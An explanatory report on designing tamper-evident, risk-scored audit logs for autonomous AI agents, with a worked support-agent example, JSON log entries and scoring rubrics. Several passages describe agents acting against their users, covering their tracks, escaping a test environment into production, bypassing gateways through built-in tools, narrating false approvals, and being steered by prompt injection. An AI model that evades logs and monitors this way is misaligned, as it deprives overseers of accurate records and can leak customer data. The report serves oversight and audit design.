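# Tamper-evident, risk-scored audit logs for autonomous AI agents: how to build them and what they can prove

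## What an agent audit log is and who might alter it

An agent audit log is a chronological record of the data an AI agent read, the functions it ran and the changes it made to other systems. Investigators, auditors and security staff use it to establish what happened. Audit logging is older than AI agents. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *audit log* in two ways, as a chronological record of system activities and as a record "providing documentary evidence of specific events".

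Using a log as evidence is demanding because it has to convince people who have some reason to doubt it, such as a regulator or a customer in a dispute. Zhao (2026) writes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Cryptography helps a good deal with later changes but much less with the question of who wrote the record. With AI agents, the writer is usually a program that the organisation under scrutiny runs.

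### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

In this report, an agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on other systems. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives deleting files, sending messages and issuing payments as typical actions. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and normally controls its log.

The model by itself only produces output. To act, it produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function, with a name such as "issue refund" and arguments such as a customer number and an amount. A separate program, the harness, picks up the request, runs the function and passes the result back to the model, which produces its next request or stops. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days.

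Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) define the harness in *Hearsay* as the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records what happens during the run. They audited sixteen agent frameworks, and in every one the harness was the only writer of the record. This is convenient for developers, but it makes the record harder to check, because the program that carried out the actions also supplies the only account of them.

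A constructed example makes this concrete. A company runs a customer-support agent, and in one session the agent takes five actions:

1. It reads one customer's record.
2. It drafts a reply to that customer.
3. It issues a refund of 40 euros.
4. It exports 12,000 customer records to a file.
5. It emails the file to an address outside the company.

The first three actions are ordinary support work. The export and the email look like a data leak, but the list alone isn't enough to confirm one. A manager may have asked for the export, and the outside address may belong to a firm that handles the company's mailings. Or somebody may have hidden an instruction in the text that the agent read, a technique known as prompt injection. The combination also matters, because companies export files and send emails all day, and either action alone might go unnoticed. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues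 argue that the unit of harm is a sequence of actions, and that an audit system has to preserve the order of the actions and the links between them.

Nian and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the recipient reports the next day that the email disclosed information it should not have. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They judge that most deployed agent systems cannot support a confident answer to any of these questions.

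### Evidence and debugging traces

Developers already collect a great deal of data about their agents, mostly debugging traces that record prompts, tool calls, timings and errors so that a developer can find out why a run went wrong. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, the usual tracing tools are designed for a cooperative operator, a log that can change, and a single party that both produces and uses the data. These assumptions are harmless for debugging, because a developer who edits her own trace misleads only herself.

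An audit log has a different reader. In the situation that Dai and colleagues study, the person examining a disputed run did not witness it and has only the record. This reader may also be on the other side of the dispute. If the 12,000 customers in the example complain, the company's own trace of the session comes from an interested party, however detailed it is.

A developer can live with gaps in a trace as long as it contains the error they are looking for, but an auditor needs to know about two separate properties, integrity and completeness. Integrity means that the recorded entries have not changed since somebody sealed them with a cryptographic check. Completeness means that every relevant action has an entry. Suppose the log of the example session contains no entry for the export. If an administrator deleted the entry after it was sealed, the log has lost its integrity, and a good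 design will reveal the deletion. If the harness never wrote the entry, the log is incomplete but its integrity is intact, so a check for alterations will find nothing wrong.

Zhao points to a related distinction in the international auditing standard ISA 315, which separates occurrence (the recorded events really happened) from completeness (the record covers every event). Occurrence also differs from integrity, because an entry about a refund that never took place can remain unaltered for years. Designers of agent logs do not always promise all three properties. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system, which protects the events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that all events do.

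### What "immutable" can mean

Product descriptions and trade articles tend to use the single word "immutable" to cover the whole subject. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for chief information security officers, advises that such logs must be immutable to prevent tampering, with additions as the only permitted change. This is a reasonable goal but an imprecise specification, because it combines four properties and an operator can have one of them without the others.

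An append-only log accepts new entries but offers no way to change or remove old ones. Vendure, a maker of e-commerce software, acknowledges in the documentation for its audit-trail plugin that anyone with direct access to the underlying database could still edit or delete entries, even though the plugin has no function for doing so. Because such changes are possible, Nian and colleagues place append-only logs near the bottom of a four-step scale of integrity, above logs with no protection and below those that use hashes or signatures.

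With write-once storage, the medium itself, rather than software, prevents recorded data from being overwritten. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, say that no cryptographic method can prevent the deletion of log entries. Prevention requires hardware, such as a writable CD-ROM, a write-once disk or a paper printout. They note that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose. However, a write-once medium also preserves any false entries it receives, and someone can still lose or destroy it.

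Tamper-resistant systems make alteration difficult, for example through access controls or hardened hardware, but resistance is a matter of degree. Schneier and Kelsey expect the tamper resistance of a device such as a smart card to keep out most attackers, and they design their log for cases where it fails. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* says that marketing departments like the word "tamper-proof", while the engineers who build the devices tend to regard it as an aspiration.

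A tamper-evident log lets somebody detect a later change but does not necessarily prevent it. For physical devices, the term refers to techniques that make tampering leave an irreversible mark. In a log, the sign of tampering is a failed mathematical check. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) explains why a designer would settle for detection. The people who may want to alter a log include insiders with high-level access who can subvert the logging system itself. Stopping them may be impossible, but detecting their changes is feasible. The paper adds that tampering will go undetected if nobody ever examines the log.

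NIST's catalogue of security controls, in the copy that Open Security Architecture publishes, also lists write-once media, storage on a physically separate system and cryptographic protection as separate enhancements to a single control on protecting audit information. A buyer offered an "immutable" log can ask which of these the product includes.

### Hashes, signatures, risk scores and SIEM

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length value. One definition in NIST's *hash function* entry compares this value to a fingerprint of the file or message, and several others require that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If someone changes the refund in the example from 40 to 400 euros, the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, which extends the check to the whole sequence.

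A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret private key, which the signer uses to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a properly implemented signature gives assurance of where the data came from, that nobody has altered it, and that the signer cannot later deny having signed. A signature gives no assurance that the signed statement is true, and a thief with a copy of the private key can produce signatures that also verify.

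A risk score is a number that rates how much harm an action might do or how suspicious it is. Drafting a reply would get a low score, and emailing 12,000 customer records to an outside address would get a high one. The score helps people decide which actions to review first, but a high score alone does not prove that anything improper happened.

Security staff rarely read such entries one log at a time. They use security information and event management (SIEM) software, which correlates logs from many systems and raises alerts. NIST's *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool* entry describes it as an application that gathers security data from different components and presents it through a single interface.

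### Who could falsify the record

The protection a log needs depends on who might try to falsify it and what they can access. For an agent's log, the parties to consider are an outside intruder, the agent, the harness and the operator, and their access differs considerably.

An outside intruder who takes over a machine can reach everything on it, including the log files and the signing key if both are stored there. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, such an attacker can try to edit, delete or reorder entries, or show different versions of the history to different people. He cannot reach copies already sent to a machine he does not control.

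Schneier and Kelsey observe that no security measure can protect log entries written after an attacker takes control of a machine, because the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. A good design can still make changes to earlier entries detectable when the machine next communicates with a trusted one. In the example, an intruder who arrives after the export has to remove an existing entry to hide it and may leave a trace, while one who arrives before the export can keep it out of the log.

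The agent starts with only the access its tools give it. A support agent that can only look up customers, issue refunds and send email cannot reach a log file. If the operator also gives it a general command line on the machine that stores the log, it may be able to delete the entry about the export. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, documented 44 incidents in its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including active attempts to cover their tracks.

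The obvious precaution is to keep the log where the agent cannot change it. The design in *Agentic process evidence* (2026) puts the log store and the signing key beyond the reach of the agent's tools, and does not accept a transcript that the agent can rewrite. This works as long as the agent acts only through its tools, which is not a safe assumption for the most capable models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent that does this can reach the same systems as an outside intruder. An outsider can also act through the agent by planting an instruction in a customer's message. This requires no access to any server, because the agent carries out the instruction with its own permissions.

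An agent can also mislead in a milder way, without tampering with the log. Part of any agent's record is the model's own words, which Dai and colleagues call narration and distinguish from tool output. If the support agent wrote that a manager had approved the export, the log would faithfully preserve that sentence even if no manager had.

The harness can falsify the log as it writes it, and a hash or signature applied afterwards protects false entries just as it protects true ones. The cause may be a simple fault. Dai and colleagues describe one in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks that accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model puts three calls into the same reply, SWE-agent rejects all of them and tells the model to send just one, but the saved record omits both the calls and the rejection. The remaining entries are all true, but a reader cannot tell from the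 record that anything is missing. A harness could also omit or invent entries by design, because its supplier or operator programmed it to, or because an attacker slipped a change into its code.

The operator normally controls the machine, the harness configuration, the keys, the storage, and who gets to see the log. It may also have a motive to alter the log. Schneier and Kelsey considered a person who controls a machine and wants to "rewrite history", and a company that has just leaked 12,000 customer records might want to do the same. Crosby and Wallach design for an untrusted logger that is the only author and signer of the log. Such a logger can roll the log back to an earlier point, add different entries from there, and abandon the original branch. Both versions are internally consistent and carry valid signatures, so a reader who sees only one can't tell that the other exists.

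An operator consists of more than one person, which makes tampering a little harder. In a teaching example by Zhao, one team exports the log of permissions and another exports the log of delivered emails, so an engineer acting alone would have trouble changing both. To an outsider, though, both teams belong to the same organisation, which could change both logs. This is a problem for honest operators too, because a company that could have rewritten its log cannot use the log alone to show that it did not.

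The operator cannot alter records that other people hold. In the example, the payment provider would have its own record of the 40-euro refund, and the mail server at the outside address would have a record of the email. Reading the customer's record, drafting the reply and exporting the 12,000 records all happened inside the company's own systems, so no outsider has a record of them.

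## Choosing where to record and what each entry contains

Dai and colleagues found that the harness writes the log in all sixteen frameworks they audited, but an operator can also record the agent's actions at a gateway, in the operating system, or at the service that receives them. The choice limits what an entry can contain. A mail server, for example, can record where a message went, but not which document led the agent to send it.

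| Recording point | What it can record | How an action can bypass it | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and results | The agent acts through code that the recorder does not cover | The operator or the agent's supplier |
| Gateway on another machine | Requested tool calls and policy verdicts, plus results if it forwards the calls | The agent uses a tool that does not go through the gateway | The operator, ideally a separate team |
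| Operating system | Processes, files and network connections on one machine | The action happens on another machine | The machine's administrator |
| Receiving service | Requests that arrive and their effects | The agent uses a different service | The service's owner, sometimes an outside company |

### Four places to record

Recording inside the harness takes the least work. Halo-record, an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan, runs inside the agent's program and writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a developer can add it with one line of code. A recorder there has access to everything the model receives, including the customer's message and any documents the agent retrieved.

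It also shares the weaknesses of the program around it. If the support agent can run a script that queries the customer database directly, the export may never reach the recorder. The company that installed the package can also remove it or, as Help Net Security notes, delete a day's entries and rebuild the chain.

A gateway puts the recorder on a machine the agent does not control. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps its policies, user keys and log on a host for which the agent has no credentials. Each user message arrives with a code computed from that user's secret key, the user and session identifiers, a hash of the message, a single-use number and the time. The gateway checks the code, rejects messages with reused numbers or times outside a 300-second window, and ties the session to that user.

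When the agent later requests a tool call, the harness must include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway looks up the user and checks whether the user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the agent has exceeded a rate limit. It then logs its decision and returns "allow" or "deny" before the call runs. By default, the harness carries out the call, so the gateway's entry for the 40-euro refund would show that the agent had permission but not whether the payment went through. In an optional mode, the gateway forwards the call itself and receives the response.

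A gateway's main weakness is that it can only record calls that reach it. Kodathala tested two agent runtimes that kept their built-in shell, file and web tools alongside the gateway, and the model used the built-in tools to perform the sensitive action without going through the gateway. The weakest of the paper's three remedies is a script that checks the configuration files for overlapping tools. A stronger one places the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps all passwords and API keys on the gateway, which adds them to a call only after allowing it. The support agent could then still run a database script, but it would have no password for the customer database.

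None of this protects the log from whoever runs the gateway or from an intruder who takes over its machine. In most companies the operator runs the gateway, so it mainly protects the log from the agent and its harness.

Checking every call also takes time, though apparently not much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a gateway from their own research group that works with 14 agent frameworks, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. Users would not notice this delay, because a model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and raised false alarms on six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

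The delay figure is more convincing than the attack figure. The 48 attacks came from a curated set, and even a random sample of 48 with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%. The false alarms could also become a nuisance, since an operator with 10,000 calls a day would have to deal with about 120 of them daily if the rate held. Kodathala reports a much smaller delay for aiAuthZ, at most 0.03 milliseconds, but this covers only the policy decision and not the network trip.

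The operating system can record some actions that bypass both the harness and the gateway, because a program must ask it to open a file or a network connection. On Linux, the audit service auditd can log these requests, and a technology called eBPF lets administrators attach small monitoring programs to them. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) points out that such a trace shows that a process opened and wrote a file, but not which of the agent's actions this was part of. For the refund, the trace might show only a connection to the payment provider. The auditd log is also a plain text file that an administrator with full access can edit unnoticed. In *hark*, an open-source agent runtime for Linux, the same component confines the agent, using the operating system's isolation features, and records its actions, so an action must escape the confinement to go unrecorded.

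The central component of Zhang's own system, PunkGo, is an ordinary program that runs on top of the operating system, although Zhang calls it a kernel. Agents submit their actions to it, and it checks their permissions and budget, adds an entry to the log and returns a receipt. This takes a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds. PunkGo does not run commands or watch them run. After running a command, the agent submits the exit code and hashes of the input and output, and PunkGo checks the format of these values but not whether they correspond to anything real. Zhang acknowledges that the log therefore contains what agents claim to have done. An agent that exported the 12,000 records and submitted nothing would leave no entry. An administrator with full access to the machine could also rewrite the log, and Zhang's design does not cover this threat.

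PunkGo also leaves out rejected requests. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, five of which exceeded the agent's permissions, and the log contained only the other 15. Zhang justifies this by saying that every attempt uses up part of a limited budget, which discourages an agent from probing its limits. But the paper places the permission check before the budget step, so a rejected request appears to use none of the budget.

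Rejected requests belong in the log because they change how an auditor interprets later ones. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email that a policy blocks, then rewrites it and gets approval. Without an entry for the first attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way around it.

The service that receives an action has the best evidence of its effect. In a teaching case by Zhao, every external email passes through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and computes a hash of each attachment. The agent and its harness cannot change this log. But the gateway has no record of drafts or of emails that a policy blocked earlier, and its log may not identify which agent sent a message. Zhao recommends attaching a shared identifier to every message so that an auditor can match the entries. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture*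 (2026) similarly proposes that web requests carry audit information.

For the support agent, the best arrangement is probably a gateway that writes the main log, with the harness adding details that only it has. The operator should also keep the logs of the mail server, the payment provider and the customer database. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) likewise recommends a separate recording component for agents whose identity an outside authority has certified, arguing that it has no incentive to omit or alter records. The software has no such incentive, but the company that configures it may.

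### One entry before the action and one after

A recorder that writes only after an action finishes can miss the actions that matter most. If the machine crashes or an intruder takes control of it during an export, the log may contain no sign that the export began. If the recorder writes an entry beforehand, the investigator at least knows that the export was about to start and that its outcome is unknown.

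The earlier entry also helps to show that a policy check took place. Sharif's first version of the format did not require this entry. In the revised version, Sharif acknowledges that a log written after the event is not evidence that a check prevented anything. The revision adds a mandatory field showing whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. The entry must come before the action when the agent's decision is to deny it or refer it to a human. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the same applies to any action that changes an external system, moves money or delegates work. A second entry then records the outcome and refers back to the first.

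However, this field doesn't prove the order, because the recorder could write both entries afterwards and label one of them "before". Sharif's own example shows that the label can be wrong. Its entry for a sanctions check is marked as written before execution but includes the call's duration of 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance. A timestamp from an outside authority would make the order easier to verify, but Sharif estimates that it would add 50 to 200 milliseconds to each request.

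The two entries can also confuse anyone who searches the log, because Sharif's format uses "success" in both with different meanings. In the earlier entry it means that the agent may proceed, and in the later one it means that the action worked. An analyst who counts successful refunds without separating earlier entries from later ones may count every refund twice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put the proposed action and its effects into a single event. This is easier to read, but the recorder cannot complete the event until the action has finished. The IETF's *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026) uses separate records. One record commits to the exact bytes of the authorised request, and a closing record contains a hash of the request the system sent. If the two do not match, the request changed after authorisation.

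### When the log is unavailable

Suppose the support agent is about to email the customer file and the log does not respond. If the agent sends the email anyway, anyone who can disable the log can make it act without a record, but if it stops, that person can shut down customer support.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, takes the strict approach to security controls in general, allowing an action only if every control that applies to it has confirmed its part. The same principle makes sense for logging when an action is hard to reverse, so the refund, the export and the email should wait until the log has stored the earlier entry. Drafting a reply does little harm, so the agent could continue and keep the entries in a local queue.

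This rule should apply only to the first write. Many designs also periodically send proof of the log's state to an outside party, and a short delay in sending it is less serious. Bindschaedler and colleagues let the agent continue during such an outage and accept that an intruder has longer to alter recent entries unnoticed. Stopping also doesn't help if the entry after the action fails, because the email has already been sent. The recorder can only try again and hold back the next risky action. If a crash has left a gap in the log, Sharif requires an error entry documenting the gap once the agent resumes.

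### What to put in an entry

No finished standard defines what an agent log should contain. The eight-field schema of Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder comes from a research paper with a prototype of about 1,500 lines of Python. *Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Sharif submitted it individually, and no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027.

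The Agent Flight Recorder's eight fields are intent, policy evaluation, human approval, execution, effects, context provenance, code provenance and delegation provenance. Each event also has a small record with a sequence number, a timestamp and the recorder's identity. Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields and a longer list of optional ones, including a risk score between 0 and 1. The table compares how the two formats cover the facts an investigator is likely to need.

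| Fact | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Hashes of the agent's program, tools and packages | Agent identifier and software version; optionally the model |
| Which human made the request | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |
| Arguments | Proposed and executed arguments in full | One hash of all the arguments |
| Policy | Rules, verdicts and policy version | Outcome; optionally a policy reference and reasons for denial |
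| Approval | Approver, the prompt they saw and the time | Optional details of a human override |
| Result | Returned value, change or error | Outcome and a hash of the response |
| Sources | Retrieved documents with hashes, earlier tool outputs and the environment | Optional hash of the input |
| Delegation | Requesting agent, its log entry and the scope of its authority | Receiving agent, a hash of the task and optional limits |
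| Order | Sequence number and a hash of the previous record | Identifier and hash of the previous record |

Neither format has a dedicated field for the human whose request started the task. The operator should add one and record how it verified the person's identity. The signed messages in aiAuthZ are one way to verify identity, but the gateway holds the same secret key as the user and could produce the same authentication code, so the code does not prove to an outsider that the user sent the message.

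The arguments need the most care because they determine what the action did. The Agent Flight Recorder stores both the action the model proposed and the command that ran, which can differ if, for example, a faulty email tool adds a second recipient. For privacy, Sharif prohibits raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores a single hash of the arguments, with any raw data in a separate system. Halo-record also hashes the arguments but adds a redacted summary, using pattern matching to remove secrets and personal data. An auditor who already has a copy of the email can check it against the hash, but cannot read the recipient's address from the hash.

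An IETF draft known as AIMS requires even less. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) describes how agents can prove their identity and permissions with existing standards. An IETF working group adopted that text and replaced it in September 2026 with its own draft, AIMS, which is still a work in progress. Zhao points out that the seven minimum audit fields in AIMS include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum by showing that the support agent asked to send an email, without showing the recipient.

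The policy field should include the policy version as well as the verdict, since the rules may have changed by the time someone reads the log. For approvals, Zhao distinguishes between a confirmation and a grant. In the teaching case, an agent emails an attachment to a press address after a user clicks to confirm in the chat window. Company policy requires a grant, which is a permission from a separate authorization server specifying the recipient and the attachment's hash. The server's log contains no such grant, so the email broke the policy even though the agent's log contains a confirmation. An approval field containing only "yes" would not distinguish between the two.

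The list of sources lets an investigator trace a harmful instruction back to the text that contained it. A gateway usually cannot supply this list, because the harness assembles the text that the model receives. If the gateway writes the entry, it should label the list as supplied by the harness. The Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues, reasoning traces vary between models, raise privacy concerns, and may be subject to contracts that forbid logging them.

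An entry needs a separate field for delegation when one agent gives work to another. Tallam treats the whole chain, from the human through each agent, as the actor, and limits its authority to actions that every member is permitted to take. Nobody can check this limit if the log records only the last agent.

Timestamps alone do not reliably show the order of events, since clocks drift and some calls run at the same time. A sequence number gives the order in which the recorder received the events, but it does not show that one event caused the next, so the Agent Flight Recorder also allows a tag for concurrent calls.

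Separate fields also make the log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the one relevant policy check. A text search returned 79 matches, while a search of the policy field returned only the correct one. They wrote the queries themselves and compared their schema with unstructured logs, so the advantage over a mature logging system is probably smaller.

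### Coverage, fidelity and missing fields

Nian and colleagues use two measures to distinguish missing entries from missing details. The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions for which the log contains anything at all:

coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

*Record fidelity* measures how completely the log describes the actions it covers. For each action, an auditor calculates what fraction of the fields needed to reconstruct its effect were recorded, then averages these fractions.

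Suppose an auditor needs four facts about each of the support agent's five actions: the tool, the arguments, the result and the time. A log that records only the tool and the time for all five actions has 100% coverage (5/5) but 50% fidelity (2/4). A log that omits the export but fully describes the other four actions has 80% coverage and 100% fidelity. Neither log is good enough, and a single combined score could hide why. Coverage is harder to measure than fidelity because the total number of relevant actions has to come from outside the log.

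Low fidelity can make a policy impossible to check. Nian and colleagues consider rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and allow three verdicts: comply, violate and undecidable. They prove that the verdict is undecidable if a required field is missing from every entry that could help decide the rule. This is because a rule can be decided only if those entries together contain all the required fields.

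If the log format has no field for an email's recipient, no one can use the log to check the rule "the agent may email customer files only to approved addresses" for any email, however many entries the log contains. Nian and colleagues say this result is not deep, but in practice it means the operator should first write down its rules and then make sure the format includes every field needed to check them.

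The proposition depends on a strict meaning of "required". Suppose a rule allows an email only if the address is approved and a manager gives permission, and the log omits the address. An auditor cannot confirm from this log that the email complied, but can still find a violation if the log shows that the manager refused. A different log may also contain the missing field, and in this case the mail server's log would.

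Hashing all the arguments together can cause the same problem less obviously. To check whether an email went to an approved address, an auditor would also have to know its exact subject, text and attachment. If the log contains a separate hash of the recipient's address, the auditor can hash each approved address and look for a match. An operator that wants to hash arguments should therefore separately hash each field used in its rules.

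### The email as a log entry

The entry below describes action 5 of the example, in which the agent emails the customer file to an outside address. The gateway writes two entries for each action, so this is the tenth entry of the session. The hashes are shortened for readability. The layout is the example company's rather than Sharif's, and its risk score runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1.

```json
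{
  "entry_id": "e-0010",
  "sequence": 10,
  "session_id": "s-4471",
  "phase": "post_execution",
  "authorization_entry_id": "e-0009",
  "started_at": "2026-11-12T14:07:31.120Z",
  "finished_at": "2026-11-12T14:07:31.482Z",
  "recorder": "tool-gateway-1",
  "agent": {
    "id": "support-agent-3",
    "version": "2.4.0",
    "model": "example-model-2026-10",
    "code_sha256": "b81e...07"
  },
  "requested_by": {
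    "user_id": "customer-30817",
    "message_id": "msg-2093",
    "verified_by": "customer_login"
  },
  "delegation": [],
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "to": ["lists@outside-firm.example"],
    "cc": [],
    "bcc": [],
    "subject": "Customer list",
    "body": "The file is attached.",
    "attachments": [
      {"name": "customers.csv", "sha256": "7e19...c3"}
    ]
  },
  "policy": {
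    "id": "support-tools",
    "version": "7",
    "rule": "send_email_any_recipient",
    "verdict": "allow"
  },
  "approval": {
    "required": false,
    "grant_id": null
  },
  "result": {
    "status": "accepted_by_mail_server",
    "mail_server_id": "mx-88213"
  },
  "context": {
    "reported_by": "harness-5.1",
    "environment": "production",
    "sources": [
      {"type": "customer_message", "id": "msg-2093", "sha256": "5c0d...e4"},
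      {"type": "tool_output", "id": "e-0008", "sha256": "7e19...c3"}
    ]
  },
  "risk_score": 100,
  "previous_entry_sha256": "d27f...6a"
}
```

The attachment has the same hash as the output of entry 8, so the agent sent the file it had just exported. The gateway allowed the email because version 7 of the policy permitted any recipient and required no approval. An investigator can use the mail server's identifier to find a separate record of the delivery. The harness also lists a customer's message among the sources, and the investigator should check that message for hidden instructions.

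The last field links the entry to the one before it. The recorder has to format the fields identically every time, because even an extra space would change the hash and break the link.

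## Scoring the risk of each action

The entry for the support agent's email has a risk score of 100. On its own, that score could mean that the email would do great damage if it was improper, that it was almost certainly improper, or some mixture of the two. An analyst would respond differently in each case.

### What the number can mean

Severity is the amount of harm an action would do if it turned out to be harmful. Probability is the chance that it is harmful. Expected harm combines them:

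expected harm = probability that the action is harmful × harm if it is

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in ten of the agent's 40-euro refunds is unjustified, and one in 500 of its customer data exports leads to a leak that costs the company 500,000 euros. The expected loss is 4 euros per refund and 1,000 euros per export. An analyst who ranked actions by probability would check the refunds first, even though an export costs the company 250 times as much on average.

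Severity is the easiest to estimate because it depends mostly on the tool and its arguments, not on anyone's intentions. An operator can use it to decide in advance which actions need approval. Estimating a probability requires evidence of how often similar actions went wrong, and most operators have few confirmed incidents. Expected harm requires both estimates, but it is the right measure for deciding how reviewers should spend their time.

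Different kinds of risk score are easy to confuse because they can share the same range. Sharif's 0-to-1 range would fit either a probability or a severity rating divided by 100.

### OWASP's score rates systems, not actions

An operator looking for a ready-made score will probably find the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. AIVSS rates vulnerabilities in systems that contain an agent rather than the agent's individual actions.

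The calculation starts from the flaw's score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The assessor then gives 0, 0.5 or 1 point to each of ten features of the agent that could make the flaw worse, including its autonomy, the power of its tools and its memory between sessions. The points feed into two formulas:

```
uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of points / 10) × threat multiplier
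AIVSS  = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional figure that the designers agreed on but have not yet checked against data.

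Suppose the support agent has a flaw that lets customers' messages steer it, with a CVSS score of 6.0, a working exploit and 5 points for the ten features. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, for a score of 7.9, or "high". Partial safeguards would reduce it to 6.6, or "medium". The score is the same whether the agent is drafting a reply or emailing 12,000 customer records, so it cannot be used as the risk score in a log entry.

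The score can still help an operator decide which agents need the closest logging. Good logs also lower the score slightly, because opacity is one of the ten features and an agent whose decisions are fully traceable gets 0 points for it. In this example, lowering opacity from 1 point to 0 would reduce the score by about 0.4 before mitigation.

OWASP also warns that the scores are ordinal. They rank risks, but the step from 5 to 6 is not the same amount of risk as the step from 9 to 10. Assessors should therefore not average them, and the same advice applies to action scores.

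### A rubric for the five actions

The simplest way to score an action is with an additive rubric, in which a person or program awards points under several headings and adds them up. The rubric below is an illustration with untested weights. It gives up to 40 points for irreversibility (how hard the action is to undo), 25 for reach (how far its effects spread beyond the session), 20 for the sensitivity of the data, and 15 for departure from the user's requested task.

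| Action | Irreversibility (40) | Reach (25) | Sensitivity (20) | Departure (15) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read one customer's record | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 2. Draft a reply | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Refund 40 euros | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 4. Export 12,000 records | 5 | 10 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| 5. Email the file outside | 40 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 100 |

The refund gets half the points for irreversibility because the company can ask for the money back but may not get it. The export gets only 5 for irreversibility because somebody can delete the file, but it involves sensitive data on thousands of people and is unrelated to one customer's question. The email gets the maximum under every heading.

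The total score is best treated as a priority for review. It combines three measures of severity (irreversibility, reach and sensitivity) with a clue to probability, which is departure from the task, so it measures neither severity nor probability alone. It also doesn't measure expected harm, which is severity multiplied by probability, because the rubric adds its factors. A score of 50 does not mean a 50% chance of harm, and the export is not half as dangerous as the email just because its score is half as high.

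Adding the points also gives some very different actions the same score. Looking up football results in the middle of a refund would score 15 points, all for departure, which is the same total as reading a customer's record for a good reason. Averaging the scores would be worse, because the session's average of 42 doesn't show that one action scored 100.

Sums can also become inflated when they count many small items. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, deal with this problem in a score for whole agents at financial institutions, which considers their potential impact, their autonomy and their tools. If each tool added points without limit, an agent with dozens of harmless tools could outrank one that can execute trades. They give each tool a weight according to its severity class and cap the total:

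tool score = the smaller of (sum of tool weights) and (a fixed maximum)

The maximum under each heading of the rubric has the same effect. But it also makes very large actions indistinguishable. For example, an email with 12 million customer records would also score 100.

### The email's score depends on the export

The email gets 100 points only if the scorer takes the earlier export into account. Scored alone, the email is a short message to one outside address, with an attachment whose contents are unknown. Nobody can take the email back, so irreversibility stays at 40. But reach falls to 15, as for the refund, and sensitivity falls to 5, as for the draft. Sending email is part of a support agent's job, so departure falls to 0. The total is 60.

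Sending an ordinary reply to a customer would also score 60. With a review threshold of 60, the company's staff would have to read every email the agent sends, and with any higher threshold they would miss the leak.

The attachment's hash links the email to the export, but deleting one row or compressing the file changes the hash and breaks the link. A safer method is to keep a list of the sensitive data the agent has handled and assume that any later outgoing message may contain that data.

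*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach with a monitor that checks an agent's planned tool calls before they run. The researchers wrote 120 sessions, 95 of which built up to something unsafe over several turns. In one, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then sends the contents to an outside web address. When the monitor checked each turn separately, it caught none of the 95. With a memory of the session, it caught all of them and raised no false alarms in the 25 harmless sessions.

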